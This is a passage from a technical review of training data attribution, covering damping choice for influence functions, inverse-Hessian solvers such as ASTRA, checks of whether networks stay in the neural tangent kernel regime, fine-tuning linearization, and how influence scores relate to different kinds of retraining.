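Normally, tuning the damping by LDS means retraining the model many times, which is the expense that influence functions are supposed to avoid. Wang, Deng and colleagues instead derive a condition under which more damping would still improve a version of LDS that uses Pearson's correlation. One side of this inequality depends on retrained models, but the other needs only the trained model and its gradients:

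ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), with tₖ = vᵀ(F + γI)⁻ᵏFv

Here v is the gradient of the model's output on a test example, and F is the average outer product of the training loss gradients, which replaces the Hessian. The score multiplies the contribution of each eigenvector of F by 1/(μ + γ), where μ is the curvature in that direction and γ is the damping. The quantity ξ measures how even these multipliers are across the directions that matter for the test example. It is close to 0 when a few low-curvature directions have much larger multipliers than the rest, and close to 1 when the damping is so large that all the multipliers are nearly equal.

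The procedure is to compute the average ξ over some test examples for each candidate γ and pick the γ whose average is closest to 0.5. Wang, Deng and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked, not because it follows from the theory. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, since ξ changes quickly with γ in this range.

They tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on digits to a transformer trained on piano music. It generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value they found. It also worked for TRAK, although they had derived it for influence functions. A simpler rule, setting γ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues of F, did not work consistently for any quantile they tried.

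This is probably the best available way to choose the damping when the goal is to rank random subsets. It is not designed to estimate the size of an effect accurately, because LDS does not depend on scale, and they did not test it on leave-one-out effects. For a wide network with a known penalty on parameter movement, the kernel formula gives the right constant for the leverage correction, so the constant does not need tuning.

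### More accurate inverse-Hessian products

The damping that a user sets may also differ from the damping that the computation applies. Large networks have Hessians too big to invert, so many implementations estimate the inverse-Hessian product iteratively. The estimate converges more slowly in low-curvature directions than in high-curvature ones. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps of size α is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With 1,000 steps of size 0.1, for example, the extra damping is 0.01. If the user had set γ to 0.0001, the effective damping would be about 100 times larger.

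A popular alternative is EKFAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with much smaller matrices. It is fast, but running it longer does not reduce its approximation error. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combine the two approaches in ASTRA. They use EKFAC to rescale the directions so that they converge at more similar speeds, then iterate with the more accurate Gauss-Newton Hessian. The first step gives the EKFAC answer, and later steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the plain iteration can need thousands.

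The comparison covered tabular data, images and a fine-tuned GPT-2, with the same damping for EKFAC and ASTRA influence functions. More accurate inverse-Hessian-vector products gave a higher LDS in almost every setting. The largest gain was for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaging scores over several trained models gave an LDS of 0.25 with EKFAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. Some of the apparent unreliability of influence functions in ordinary networks therefore comes from poor numerical solutions rather than from the formula. But even a perfect solver would leave the leverage error, because the two-point calculation uses an exact inverse and still recovers only 42% of the effect.

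Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that low-curvature directions contain useful information. When they removed the parts of the solution in directions below a chosen curvature, the LDS fell considerably on two image sets. Each of their LDS curves is for a single test example, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

This seems to conflict with the result that a hundredfold increase in damping tripled the LDS, since damping suppresses these directions. The solver may explain part of the difference. That experiment computed influence functions with an iterative method that had a default limit of only 10 steps, and a larger damping constant makes the equations easier to solve. An accurate solver may work best with less damping than a poor one, so it makes sense to choose the solver before tuning the damping.

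Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. They trained the networks on images of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting, and compared the exact Hessian with four increasingly crude approximations. More accurate curvature gave a higher LDS. Making the networks deeper lowered the LDS for every method, while increasing the width from 32 to 128 units had little effect.

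Hong and colleagues also measured how much each approximation contributed to the drop in LDS in an eight-layer network. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version accounted for 72% of the drop after 10 epochs but only 5% after 1,000, when the training errors were small. By then, ignoring curvature between layers was the largest source, at 47%. They used no damping and instead discarded every direction with curvature below 0.0001. They didn't test other cutoffs, and the ASTRA results suggest that this choice could matter.

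## Testing whether a finite network behaves like its kernel

The formulas for leverage and its correction are exact only if the network stays close to a linear model with a fixed kernel during training, which width alone does not guarantee. Three checks test whether a particular network does this. They can give different results because each detects a different kind of departure from the linear model.

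### Outputs, kernel and linear approximation

The first check compares the trained network's outputs with the kernel predictor's on held-out data. It requires the kernel matrix of the whole training set. For 50,000 images and a single output, that matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of images. The result is bad if the gap between the two sets of outputs is large relative to the predictions, or if it doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

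A bad result with the infinite-width kernel does not prove that the network learned features, because part of the deviation may exist before training starts. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) cites several studies that found considerable deviations from the infinite-width kernel. Using the network's own initial kernel, as Lee and colleagues did in their experiments, removes the part that exists before training. The kernel formula also assumes that outputs start at zero, so it helps to subtract the initial outputs from the network's predictions throughout training.

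The second check measures how much the empirical NTK changes during training. We can take 100 examples, compute their gradients before and after training, and compare the two resulting 100 × 100 kernel matrices. This takes one backward pass per example and output at each checkpoint, so it is practical even for large networks. If the change is about as large as the kernel itself, the network is clearly not behaving like a fixed kernel.

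Smaller changes are harder to judge. If every kernel value doubles, the factor cancels in k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, so a network trained without a penalty still ends at the same predictions. With a penalty, doubling the values has the same effect on the final predictions as halving λ. Changes in the relative sizes of the kernel values matter more, because they alter which examples count as similar. Even a 1% change can be too much, because for 5,000 images typically 60° apart, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is above 800. A 1% change could therefore be as large as 8, twice a ridge parameter of 4.

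For the third check, we train the network's linear approximation alongside it, from the same starting point and on the same batches, and compare their outputs throughout training. This needs no kernel matrix and works with any loss or optimizer, but it at least doubles the compute needed for training. The check fails if the gap between the outputs keeps growing or the accuracies clearly differ. With squared error and plain gradient descent, we can instead hold the initial kernel fixed and compute how the outputs would evolve.

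*Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) reports three measurements for networks trained to solve differential equations: the error of the initial kernel, the kernel's largest drift during training, and the final gap between the network and a model with a frozen kernel. Together, these distinguish a mismatch present at the start from one that arose during training. The study has 110 runs at each of seven widths, but each run lasted only 3,000 steps, so it cannot rule out later drift.

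None of the three checks tests attribution directly, and they may miss errors larger than the effect of removing one image. Zhang and Zhang's width experiment compared removal effects directly, and a few dozen retrainings of that kind are worth doing even when a network passes all three checks.

### Output scale

A model with two parameters shows that something other than width controls these results. Let its output be f = s(ab − 1), where a and b both start at 1 and s is a fixed scale. Suppose it is trained without a penalty until it outputs the label, 1. The gradient is (sb, sa), so the kernel value is s²(a² + b²), which starts at 2s². The two parameters stay equal during training, and fitting the label requires ab = 1 + 1/s. The kernel value therefore ends at 2s²(1 + 1/s), which is an increase by a fraction 1/s.

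| Scale s | Growth of the kernel | Output when the linear model reaches 0.5 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.51 | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.501 | 1 |

At s = 1, the model's final output equals the kernel predictor's, so it passes the first check, but it fails the other two. At s = 100, it passes all three with the same two parameters.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this is general. Almost any differentiable model trains lazily if its output starts at zero and a large enough factor multiplies it. They compare how much one gradient step reduces the loss with how much it changes the gradients. Training is lazy if the network fits the data before its gradients have had time to change. For squared error, this happens when

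(initial error) × (size of the output's second derivatives) / (size of its gradient)²

is much less than 1. In the two-parameter model, the expression equals 1/(2s). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can also be lazy when the expression is large.

For a two-layer network with m units and an output factor c, Chizat and colleagues show that the expression is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mc). With c = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens, but with c = 1/m, the second term stays of order 1. Non-lazy infinite-width limits can outperform lazy ones, according to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023).

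The size of the initial weights also affects whether a network behaves like its kernel. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on data generated by a network with three units, and found that large initial weights made training lazy but increased the test error. In Zhang and Zhang's design, small initial weights keep the outputs near zero but also make it easier for a ReLU to switch on or off. Subtracting the initial outputs would have avoided this trade-off.

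A network that passes the checks may also be less accurate. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition got worse as they became lazy, until they did no better than some classical linear methods.

### Depth

Depth can also make a network lazy, depending on how its layers are scaled. Each of the L blocks in a residual network adds a correction to its input, and one can multiply every correction by L⁻ᵖ to limit their sum. *MuCon* (2026) analyzes the effect of p when each block multiplies its input by two weight matrices and training changes each matrix by an amount of order Lᵖ⁻¹. Changing one matrix at a time alters the correction by an amount of order L⁻¹. Changing both at once adds a nonlinear term of order Lᵖ⁻², so the ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is of order Lᵖ⁻¹.

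With p = 1/2 and 100 blocks, the nonlinear part is about a tenth of the linear part, and this ratio keeps shrinking as the network gets deeper. With p = 1, the ratio does not depend on depth. *Don't be lazy* (2025) recommends p = 1 for deep transformers for this reason. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) tested exponents of 0, 1/2 and 1 with two newer optimizers, and loss fell steadily with depth only for p = 1. Researchers are therefore choosing scaling rules to keep networks out of the regime where the kernel formulas hold.

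### Learning rate

The theorems about wide networks assume a small learning rate, and a rate that is small enough at one width may be too large at another. In *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), networks with 128 to 512 units stayed fairly close to their initial kernels at a learning rate of 0.001, and one of the kernel's eigenvalues drifted by 22% or less. At 1,024 units, the same rate produced a drift of 83%. Halving the rate reduced the drift to 26% and the distance the parameters moved from 1.87 to 0.158. Someone who tested only the higher rate would have concluded that extra width pushed the network away from its kernel.

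*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary classifiers can enter the kernel regime. Ordinary code leaves out the factor of 1/√m, where m is the network's width, so the kernel grows in proportion to m and a gradient step of size η changes the output by about ηm. To keep the outputs bounded, η must shrink like 1/m. With η scaled this way, the hidden activations change less and less as m grows, and the network enters the kernel regime.

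However, the learning rates that work best in practice shrink much more slowly with width, often like 1/√m. Haas and colleagues trace the difference to the loss function. With squared error, very large outputs produce very large errors and even larger updates, so training diverges. With cross-entropy, the error signal depends on the outputs only through the softmax, so it stays bounded. They prove that training with cross-entropy is therefore stable at learning rates up to order 1/√m. At that rate, the outputs grow like √m and the hidden layers keep learning features at any width. Making the network four times wider would mean halving the learning rate instead of quartering it, and the outputs would roughly double.

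The proof covers fully connected networks trained for a fixed number of steps with stochastic gradient descent, but the experiments also include Adam and GPT-type language models. Widening a classifier and retuning its learning rate, as most people do, may bring it no closer to kernel regression. Retuning also makes experiments on width and influence functions hard to compare unless they report how the learning rate changed.

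### Cross-entropy without a penalty

Without a penalty like the one Plenk and colleagues studied, training with cross-entropy eventually moves a finite network's kernel away from its infinite-width limit, even at a low learning rate. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved this by contradiction for fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width. If the kernel stayed close to its limit throughout training, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above zero, and the network would keep learning until the loss approached zero. With cross-entropy, this requires the outputs, and therefore the parameters, to grow without bound. But then the kernel would also grow without bound, so it could not have stayed close to its limit.

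According to the theorem, the kernel differs from its limit by at least λmin/(2n²) for some pair of inputs at some point in training, where n is the number of training examples and λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. Extra width does not lower this bound, but the bound is tiny. If each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself, λmin is at most 1, so for 10,000 examples the bound is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹.

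The experiments show much larger changes. Yu and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 units per layer on six points around a circle with alternating labels. The outputs kept growing over 10,000 epochs, and the kernel moved far from its starting values. A narrower network that separated odd from even digits behaved similarly over 100,000 epochs. Yu and colleagues leave open how fast the kernel diverges and whether it grows without limit.

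In a very wide network, the departure may be too slow to matter. With a fixed kernel and a single training example from the positive class, the output f after training time t satisfies

f + eᶠ = 1 + Kt

where K is the kernel value of the example with itself. The output therefore grows only like the logarithm of time, and training 1,000 times longer adds about 7 to it. So it makes sense to measure the drift when training actually stops.

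### Does attention rule out the kernel regime?

Attention lets each position in a transformer's input text collect information from other positions, giving more weight to similar ones. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) conclude that a simplified form of attention stays out of the kernel regime unless the network is impractically wide. They argue that this removes the theoretical basis for influence scores in transformers.

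Their attention step has no trainable parameters. They stack the training images as the rows of a matrix X, scale each to length 1, and replace X with XXᵀX. Each image becomes a sum of all the training images, weighted by their similarity to it. The step therefore mixes information between training examples, whereas attention in a transformer mixes it between positions within one input. They rescale the summed images to length 1 and pass them to the two-layer ReLU network that Zhang and Zhang used. For comparison, they train the same network on the original images.

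Write G = XXᵀ for the matrix of similarities between the images. Before rescaling, the similarity matrix after the attention step is

(XXᵀX)(XXᵀX)ᵀ = G³

so the step cubes every eigenvalue. It also cubes the condition number, which here means the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. Minoza and colleagues measured this ratio for G as about 1,200 on MNIST and 8,700 on CIFAR-10. Their theorem gives a required width of order C⁶ n log n, where C is the condition number of G and n is the number of images. For MNIST, 1,200⁶ is about 3 × 10¹⁸ and n log n is about 660,000, so the width comes to about 2 × 10²⁴. For CIFAR-10, it is above 10²⁹.

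The cubing is algebraically correct, but the conclusion about width does not follow. The proof gives an upper bound on the error of a finite-width kernel, so it can show that a sufficiently wide network is close to its infinite-width limit, but not that a narrower one is far from it. Minoza and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the condition is sufficient and that they have no matching lower bound.

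The same reasoning would also rule out the plain ReLU network. The paper gives the network's required width as C² n log n in one place, about 10¹² for MNIST, and as n log n in another, about 660,000. Both exceed 100,000, the paper's limit for a practical width. Yet the paper presents the ReLU network, with at most 4,096 units, as its example of convergence.

The proof also has a gap. It requires a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel, which it derives from the smallest eigenvalue of G³. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, that eigenvalue is zero, so the inequality gives a bound of zero. The paper uses the smallest positive eigenvalue instead, which the inequality does not justify.

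The attention step is fixed preprocessing that produces inputs of length 1, so Zhang and Zhang's theorem applies directly when the loss is squared error. The required width is also enormous, but it does not depend on the condition number of the inputs, so it is the same with and without attention.

### The measured distances

Minoza and colleagues also measured the distance between each trained network's predictions and those of its infinite-width kernel:

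| Data and network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

They emphasize that the ReLU network gets closer to its kernel as it widens, while the attention network does not. But on CIFAR-10, the attention network is closer to its kernel than the ReLU network is at every width listed, and at 4,096 units its distance is less than a quarter of the ReLU network's. On MNIST, the ReLU network's distance from its kernel falls by only 13% as its width m grows 256-fold, whereas a distance proportional to 1/√m would have shrunk by a factor of 16.

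These distances also reflect differences unrelated to width. In the ten-class experiments, the networks trained with cross-entropy, while the kernel predictor fits labels of 0 and 1 by ridge regression, so the two would disagree even at infinite width. Their penalties also differ in relative strength, because both use λ = 0.001 but the training loss averages over the n images while the kernel objective sums over them. To match the network's penalty on 60,000 images, the kernel predictor would need a ridge parameter of 60. The attention network's distance rises with width, but we can't tell from this comparison whether attention is the cause.

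A second measurement avoids these problems by comparing the kernel matrices directly. The angle between the finite-width and infinite-width matrices shrinks as width grows, for both the attention network and the ReLU network. Minoza and colleagues reconcile this with their claim by saying that the eigenvectors align while the eigenvalues remain amplified. But the infinite-width kernel includes the same attention step, so its eigenvalues are amplified by the same amount, and the amplification cannot explain a gap between the two kernels.

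They also tried attention with a softmax, as in real transformers but still across the training set, and found almost no angle at any width. They correctly dismiss this result, because the similarity scores were so close together that the softmax averaged the images almost evenly, making them all nearly the same vector. Anyone who uses the angle as a check should therefore also confirm that the kernel distinguishes between inputs.

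### Influence scores that change sign

The paper's other evidence concerns how stable the influence scores are. Minoza and colleagues took the 10% of training images with the highest scores, meaning the most helpful ones, and changed each pixel by up to 0.03 in an adversarially chosen direction. They then counted how many of the scores changed sign:

| Task | ReLU | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 3.3% | 28.9% |
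| MNIST, two classes | 8.4% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 3.1% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 15.5% | 14.0% |

Attention made the scores much less stable in three of the four tasks, but made no real difference in telling cars from planes. Minoza and colleagues suggest that these two classes have a lower condition number because the images are more alike, but they give no measured value. The two-class networks were also trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, which may have contributed.

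A score can change sign and still be accurate, because the perturbation may have turned a helpful image into a harmful one. Only retraining could show whether it did, but the paper computes all its scores from the leave-one-out formula, using each finite network's own kernel. That formula also holds the attention features fixed, although removing an image would change the features of every other image.

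Frequent sign changes also don't show that a network is outside the kernel regime. The paper's explanation for them comes from kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so it would also apply at infinite width. About 1,600 units are enough to bring this kind of sensitivity within 5% of its infinite-width value, according to an estimate in the paper's appendix. Training on adversarial images raised the ReLU network's rate of sign changes on MNIST from 3.3% to 43.4%, so the rate depends heavily on how a network was trained.

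Influence scores may still be less stable after an operation that cubes the eigenvalues, because it makes the kernel more sensitive to small changes in the data. That wouldn't establish that influence functions fail for transformers. Koh and Liang's derivation requires a minimum with an invertible Hessian but makes no assumption about how far the parameters moved to reach it, which is why some methods use a kernel computed after training.

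### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The kernel description may fit fine-tuning better than training from scratch, because a pretrained model already has useful features and often needs only small changes. Chizat and colleagues' criterion supports this, since the quantity that must be small for the description to hold is proportional to the initial error.

The kernel formulas need one adjustment. A pretrained model's outputs do not start at zero, so the kernel has to fit the difference between each label and the model's initial output:

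f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(y − f₀)

Here f₀(x) is the pretrained model's output at x, and f₀ in the last bracket is the vector of its outputs on the fine-tuning examples. Removing a fine-tuning example does not change the pretrained model, so the removal formula and the leverages still apply.

Malladi and colleagues developed the theory for language models in 2023. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026), they proved that fine-tuning with prompts can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions. A prompt can turn a classification task into predicting a missing word, which the model has already learned to do. Meaningful prompts were important for kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues also bounded how much the kernel changes under LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.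 But their experiments showed that some fine-tuning does not follow the kernel. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) also describes the kernel result as depending on the prompts and the scale of training.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested whether a penalty on distance from the pretrained parameters would keep fine-tuning close to its linear approximation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA. One task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and another was to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). Some of their results were:

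| Task and penalty | Parameter movement | Gap from linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, λ = 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| CoLA, λ = 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA, λ = 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| SST-2, λ = 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| SST-2, λ = 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2, λ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| SST-2, λ = 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap on both tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty of 50 reduced the gap further but lowered accuracy by five percentage points on CoLA and two on SST-2. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.1 produced a larger gap than no penalty, even though the parameters moved less, so parameter movement is a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

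Even the smaller gaps may still be large. On SST-2, the KL divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities was 0.43 at λ = 10 and 0.54 without a penalty. If these are averages per example, 0.5 is roughly the divergence between a prediction of 50% and one of 90%. The theory doesn't show that the gap stays small either. With a penalty, the bound on parameter movement stops growing, but the bound on the gap between the two models keeps growing with training time. The theory also assumes squared error and gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and the AdamW optimizer.

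Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel for a sample of 32 examples in much less time than fine-tuning took. The computation took 33 seconds for CoLA, compared with 187 seconds for fine-tuning, and about four minutes for a large set of Yelp reviews, compared with almost 13 hours. A sample this small is enough to track the kernel's drift, but computing exact removal effects requires the kernel for every fine-tuning example.

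In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) fine-tuned a model on one example at a time and measured how the loss changed on each of the others. They reasoned that if the kernel description holds, training on example A should change the loss on B as much as training on B changes the loss on A. This was roughly true for a small convolutional network that had learned to classify clothing and was then fine-tuned on single handwritten digits.

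The evidence for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, is unclear. Matelsky and colleagues report that the effects were generally asymmetrical, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the effects of fine-tuning as symmetrical and those of prompting as asymmetrical.

Symmetry is also weak evidence that a network's kernel stays fixed during training. After one small gradient step on example A, the loss on example B changes by about −η∇L(A)·∇L(B), which is the same if A and B trade places. This holds for any differentiable model, even if its kernel changes over a full training run. Asymmetry can also come from an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. The test mainly shows whether a single update is small enough for a first-order approximation.

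None of these studies compares the kernel's predicted removal effects with actual retraining. That comparison would be practical for small fine-tuning tasks. At 187 seconds per run, leaving out 100 CoLA examples one at a time would take a little over five hours, although averaging over several random seeds would multiply that time.

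## Deciding which kind of retraining the scores should predict

In a very wide network, the choice of how to retrain can completely change the result of a leave-one-out test. In the two-point example without a penalty, the network fits both labels. Removing the first point and retraining from the original initialization (cold-start retraining) lowers the test prediction by 1.083, while retraining from the trained parameters (warm-start retraining) leaves it unchanged. The influence function also gives zero, so it predicts the warm-start result exactly but misses the entire cold-start effect.

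Many parameter settings fit the remaining labels. Bae and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a quadratic loss stops at the solution nearest to its starting point. A cold start therefore ends at the solution nearest to the initialization, while a warm start is already at a solution and stays there. In the kernel regime, a penalty on movement from the initialization gives the loss a single minimum that both starts reach, so Zhang and Zhang's formulas, with λ above zero, describe both experiments. The loss of an ordinary network can have many minima even with weight decay.

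### Five differences between retraining and the score

Bae and colleagues go from cold-start retraining to the influence function in five steps and measure how much each step changes the result:

- The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained parameters instead of the initialization.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts like a penalty that holds the retrained parameters near the trained ones.
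- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped before reaching a minimum. Retraining then also fits the other examples better, which has nothing to do with the removal.
- The linearization error comes from replacing the network and its loss with local approximations and extrapolating from a small change in an example's weight to its removal.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

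The two-point example can show all of these except the last. Suppose the network trains without a penalty and stops when it has learned half of each label. Its test prediction is then 0.541. We remove the second point, using a damping constant of 1/3 where damping applies:

| Experiment | Change in the test prediction |
|---|---|
| Cold start, same training time | −0.075 |
| Warm start, trained to convergence | +0.361 |
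| Warm start with the damping penalty | +0.217 |
| The same, without the extra fitting | −0.108 |
| Influence function | −0.045 |

The warm start gets the sign wrong because the network was only half trained. Continuing to train on both points would have raised the prediction by 0.541. The effect of removing the second point is to reduce this rise by 0.180.

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on real data, as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training set. For logistic regression, every part rounded to zero. Some of the results for networks were:

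| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three parts make up most of the total. Bae and colleagues call them gaps instead of errors because they are differences between the answers to different questions. In their view, the influence function mostly gives an accurate answer to a different question from the one people thought they were asking.

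They also varied the width of a network with two hidden layers from 16 to 8,192 units. The linearization error fell as width grew, which is consistent with the kernel theory. But it was already one of the smallest of the five parts, so reducing it brings influence scores only slightly closer to the results of retraining. More weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap.

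Linearization errors here are absolute distances, so an error of 0.000 may not mean that the estimate is accurate. Removing one example from thousands changes the outputs very little, so an estimate that captured only a tenth of the change could still have an error that rounds to zero. This matters most for networks that nearly fit their data, because their training gradients are tiny.

### The question that influence functions answer

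If we keep the damping penalty and remove the effect of extra training, we get what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the trained parameters, whether or not they have converged, and γ for the damping. The PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalizes changes in the network's predictions on the training set. Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss on example j lies above its straight-line approximation at the trained network's output. For half the squared error, it is simply

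Dⱼ(θ) = ½(f(xⱼ; θ) − f(xⱼ; θˢ))²

so the network trains on its own earlier predictions instead of the labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Without the second term, the best choice is to stay at θˢ, even if training had stopped early. Any movement is therefore a response to removing z.

Bae and colleagues compared the influence function's estimates of the change in test loss with three kinds of retraining on 6,000 MNIST digits. Pearson's correlations were:

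| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates match the PBRF much better than either kind of ordinary retraining. But the Pearson correlation of −0.55 doesn't show that influence functions get the order backwards. Spearman's correlation for the same comparison was 0.01, which suggests that a few extreme values produced the −0.55. An appendix to the paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment. For each network, Bae and colleagues removed only 20 images, chosen at random. With 20 unrelated pairs of values, a correlation beyond ±0.44 occurs about one time in 20.

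Their cold start also ran for 50% more epochs than the original training, so it included some effect of training longer. To separate out this effect, they tried a two-stage comparison. They continued training once with all the data and once without the removed example, then took the difference. The correlation between influence estimates and warm-start retraining rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.44 to 0.92 on the UCI Energy data. Much of the apparent failure under warm starts therefore came from a poor experiment. The two-stage comparison needs no special objective, so it is a sensible minimum for anyone using warm starts.

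### The response function in the kernel regime

The PBRF also has a closed form for a wide network with squared error. For the removed point i, the first two terms of the objective contribute

½(fᵢ − fᵢˢ)² − ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)²

where fᵢˢ is the trained network's prediction for that point. The squares of fᵢ cancel, so the point no longer adds any curvature. What remains is the Newton step that the leverage correction uses, with γ as the penalty. It follows that

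influence function = (1 − hᵢ) × PBRF

where hᵢ is the leverage computed with the damping. The linearization error that Bae and colleagues measure therefore has two sources. The network's outputs are not linear in its parameters, and the effect of removal is not linear in the example's weight. Width reduces the first source but leaves the second, which is the leverage error. Correlations can't reveal this error if all the leverages are similar.

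The formula also shows when the PBRF agrees with ordinary retraining. If a wide network trains to convergence with ridge parameter λ, and the damping is the same penalty, the PBRF equals the exact kernel effect. If the network trains without a penalty until it fits every label, the PBRF is zero, as are the warm-start effect and the influence function. A perfect match with the PBRF then gives no information about the cold-start effect of 1.083.

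Between these cases, the PBRF can depend heavily on the damping. In the half-trained example, it is −0.108 with a damping of 1/3, but −5.9 with a damping of 0.01. No ordinary retraining in this example changes the prediction by close to 5.9. After the removal, only the damping penalty limits movement in directions that the removed point alone had constrained. Two isolated points are an extreme case, and most examples in a large dataset have neighbours that limit the movement. Still, a study that uses the PBRF as ground truth should report results for several damping constants.

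### Is this what a user wants to know?

Testing whether a model would have given the same answer if a document had never been in its training set means retraining from a cold start without that document. The PBRF starts with a model that has already learned from the document and raises its loss on that document while holding its other predictions in place. This need not undo what the model learned. If the document helped form features the model now uses for other examples, holding those predictions in place may preserve the features. The difference matters when deciding credit or payment.

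Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications rarely depend on exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of a set of 6,000 digits and ranked the examples by each one's influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions performed similarly. They also argue that the influence function may be more useful than retraining when a network has not converged, because it leaves out the effect of training longer.

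This is a good defence for finding wrong labels, where a ranking is enough and a person checks the results. It is less convincing for predicting what a model would have done without an example. Cold-start retraining with the same amount of training matches that question most closely. A warm start is the right test for someone who plans to delete an example from a model already in use and continue training, because it follows the same procedure.

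### Predictions that fade as training continues

A user who wants to predict the effect of retraining from a warm start still has to decide how long to retrain. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues argue that influence functions can predict only a limited number of steps. They first prove that if a network is at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, a small change in an example's weight creates a new such point nearby, in the direction given by the influence function. A lack of convexity is therefore not the main problem, but retraining may not reach the new point.

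Their main concern is that two training runs with slightly different losses can drift apart. They prove an upper bound on this distance that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. To test whether the distance itself grows this way, they continued training from a checkpoint with 16 examples given extra weight. They used BERT, a language model, on film-review sentiment and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and kept the order of the batches fixed. In both cases, the distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

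They then lowered the weights of 32 training examples, one at a time, and measured the effects on 16 test examples as training continued. After a few steps, influence scores predicted these effects well for BERT, but the correlation soon dropped and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. Different random seeds therefore don't fully explain why the correlation fades.

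This behaviour departs from the kernel regime. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, so a stable gradient step on the same loss can't push two networks further apart. The small change in one example's weight can still separate them, but later steps don't amplify the separation. Exponential growth requires a loss that curves downwards in some direction, or gradients that change during training.

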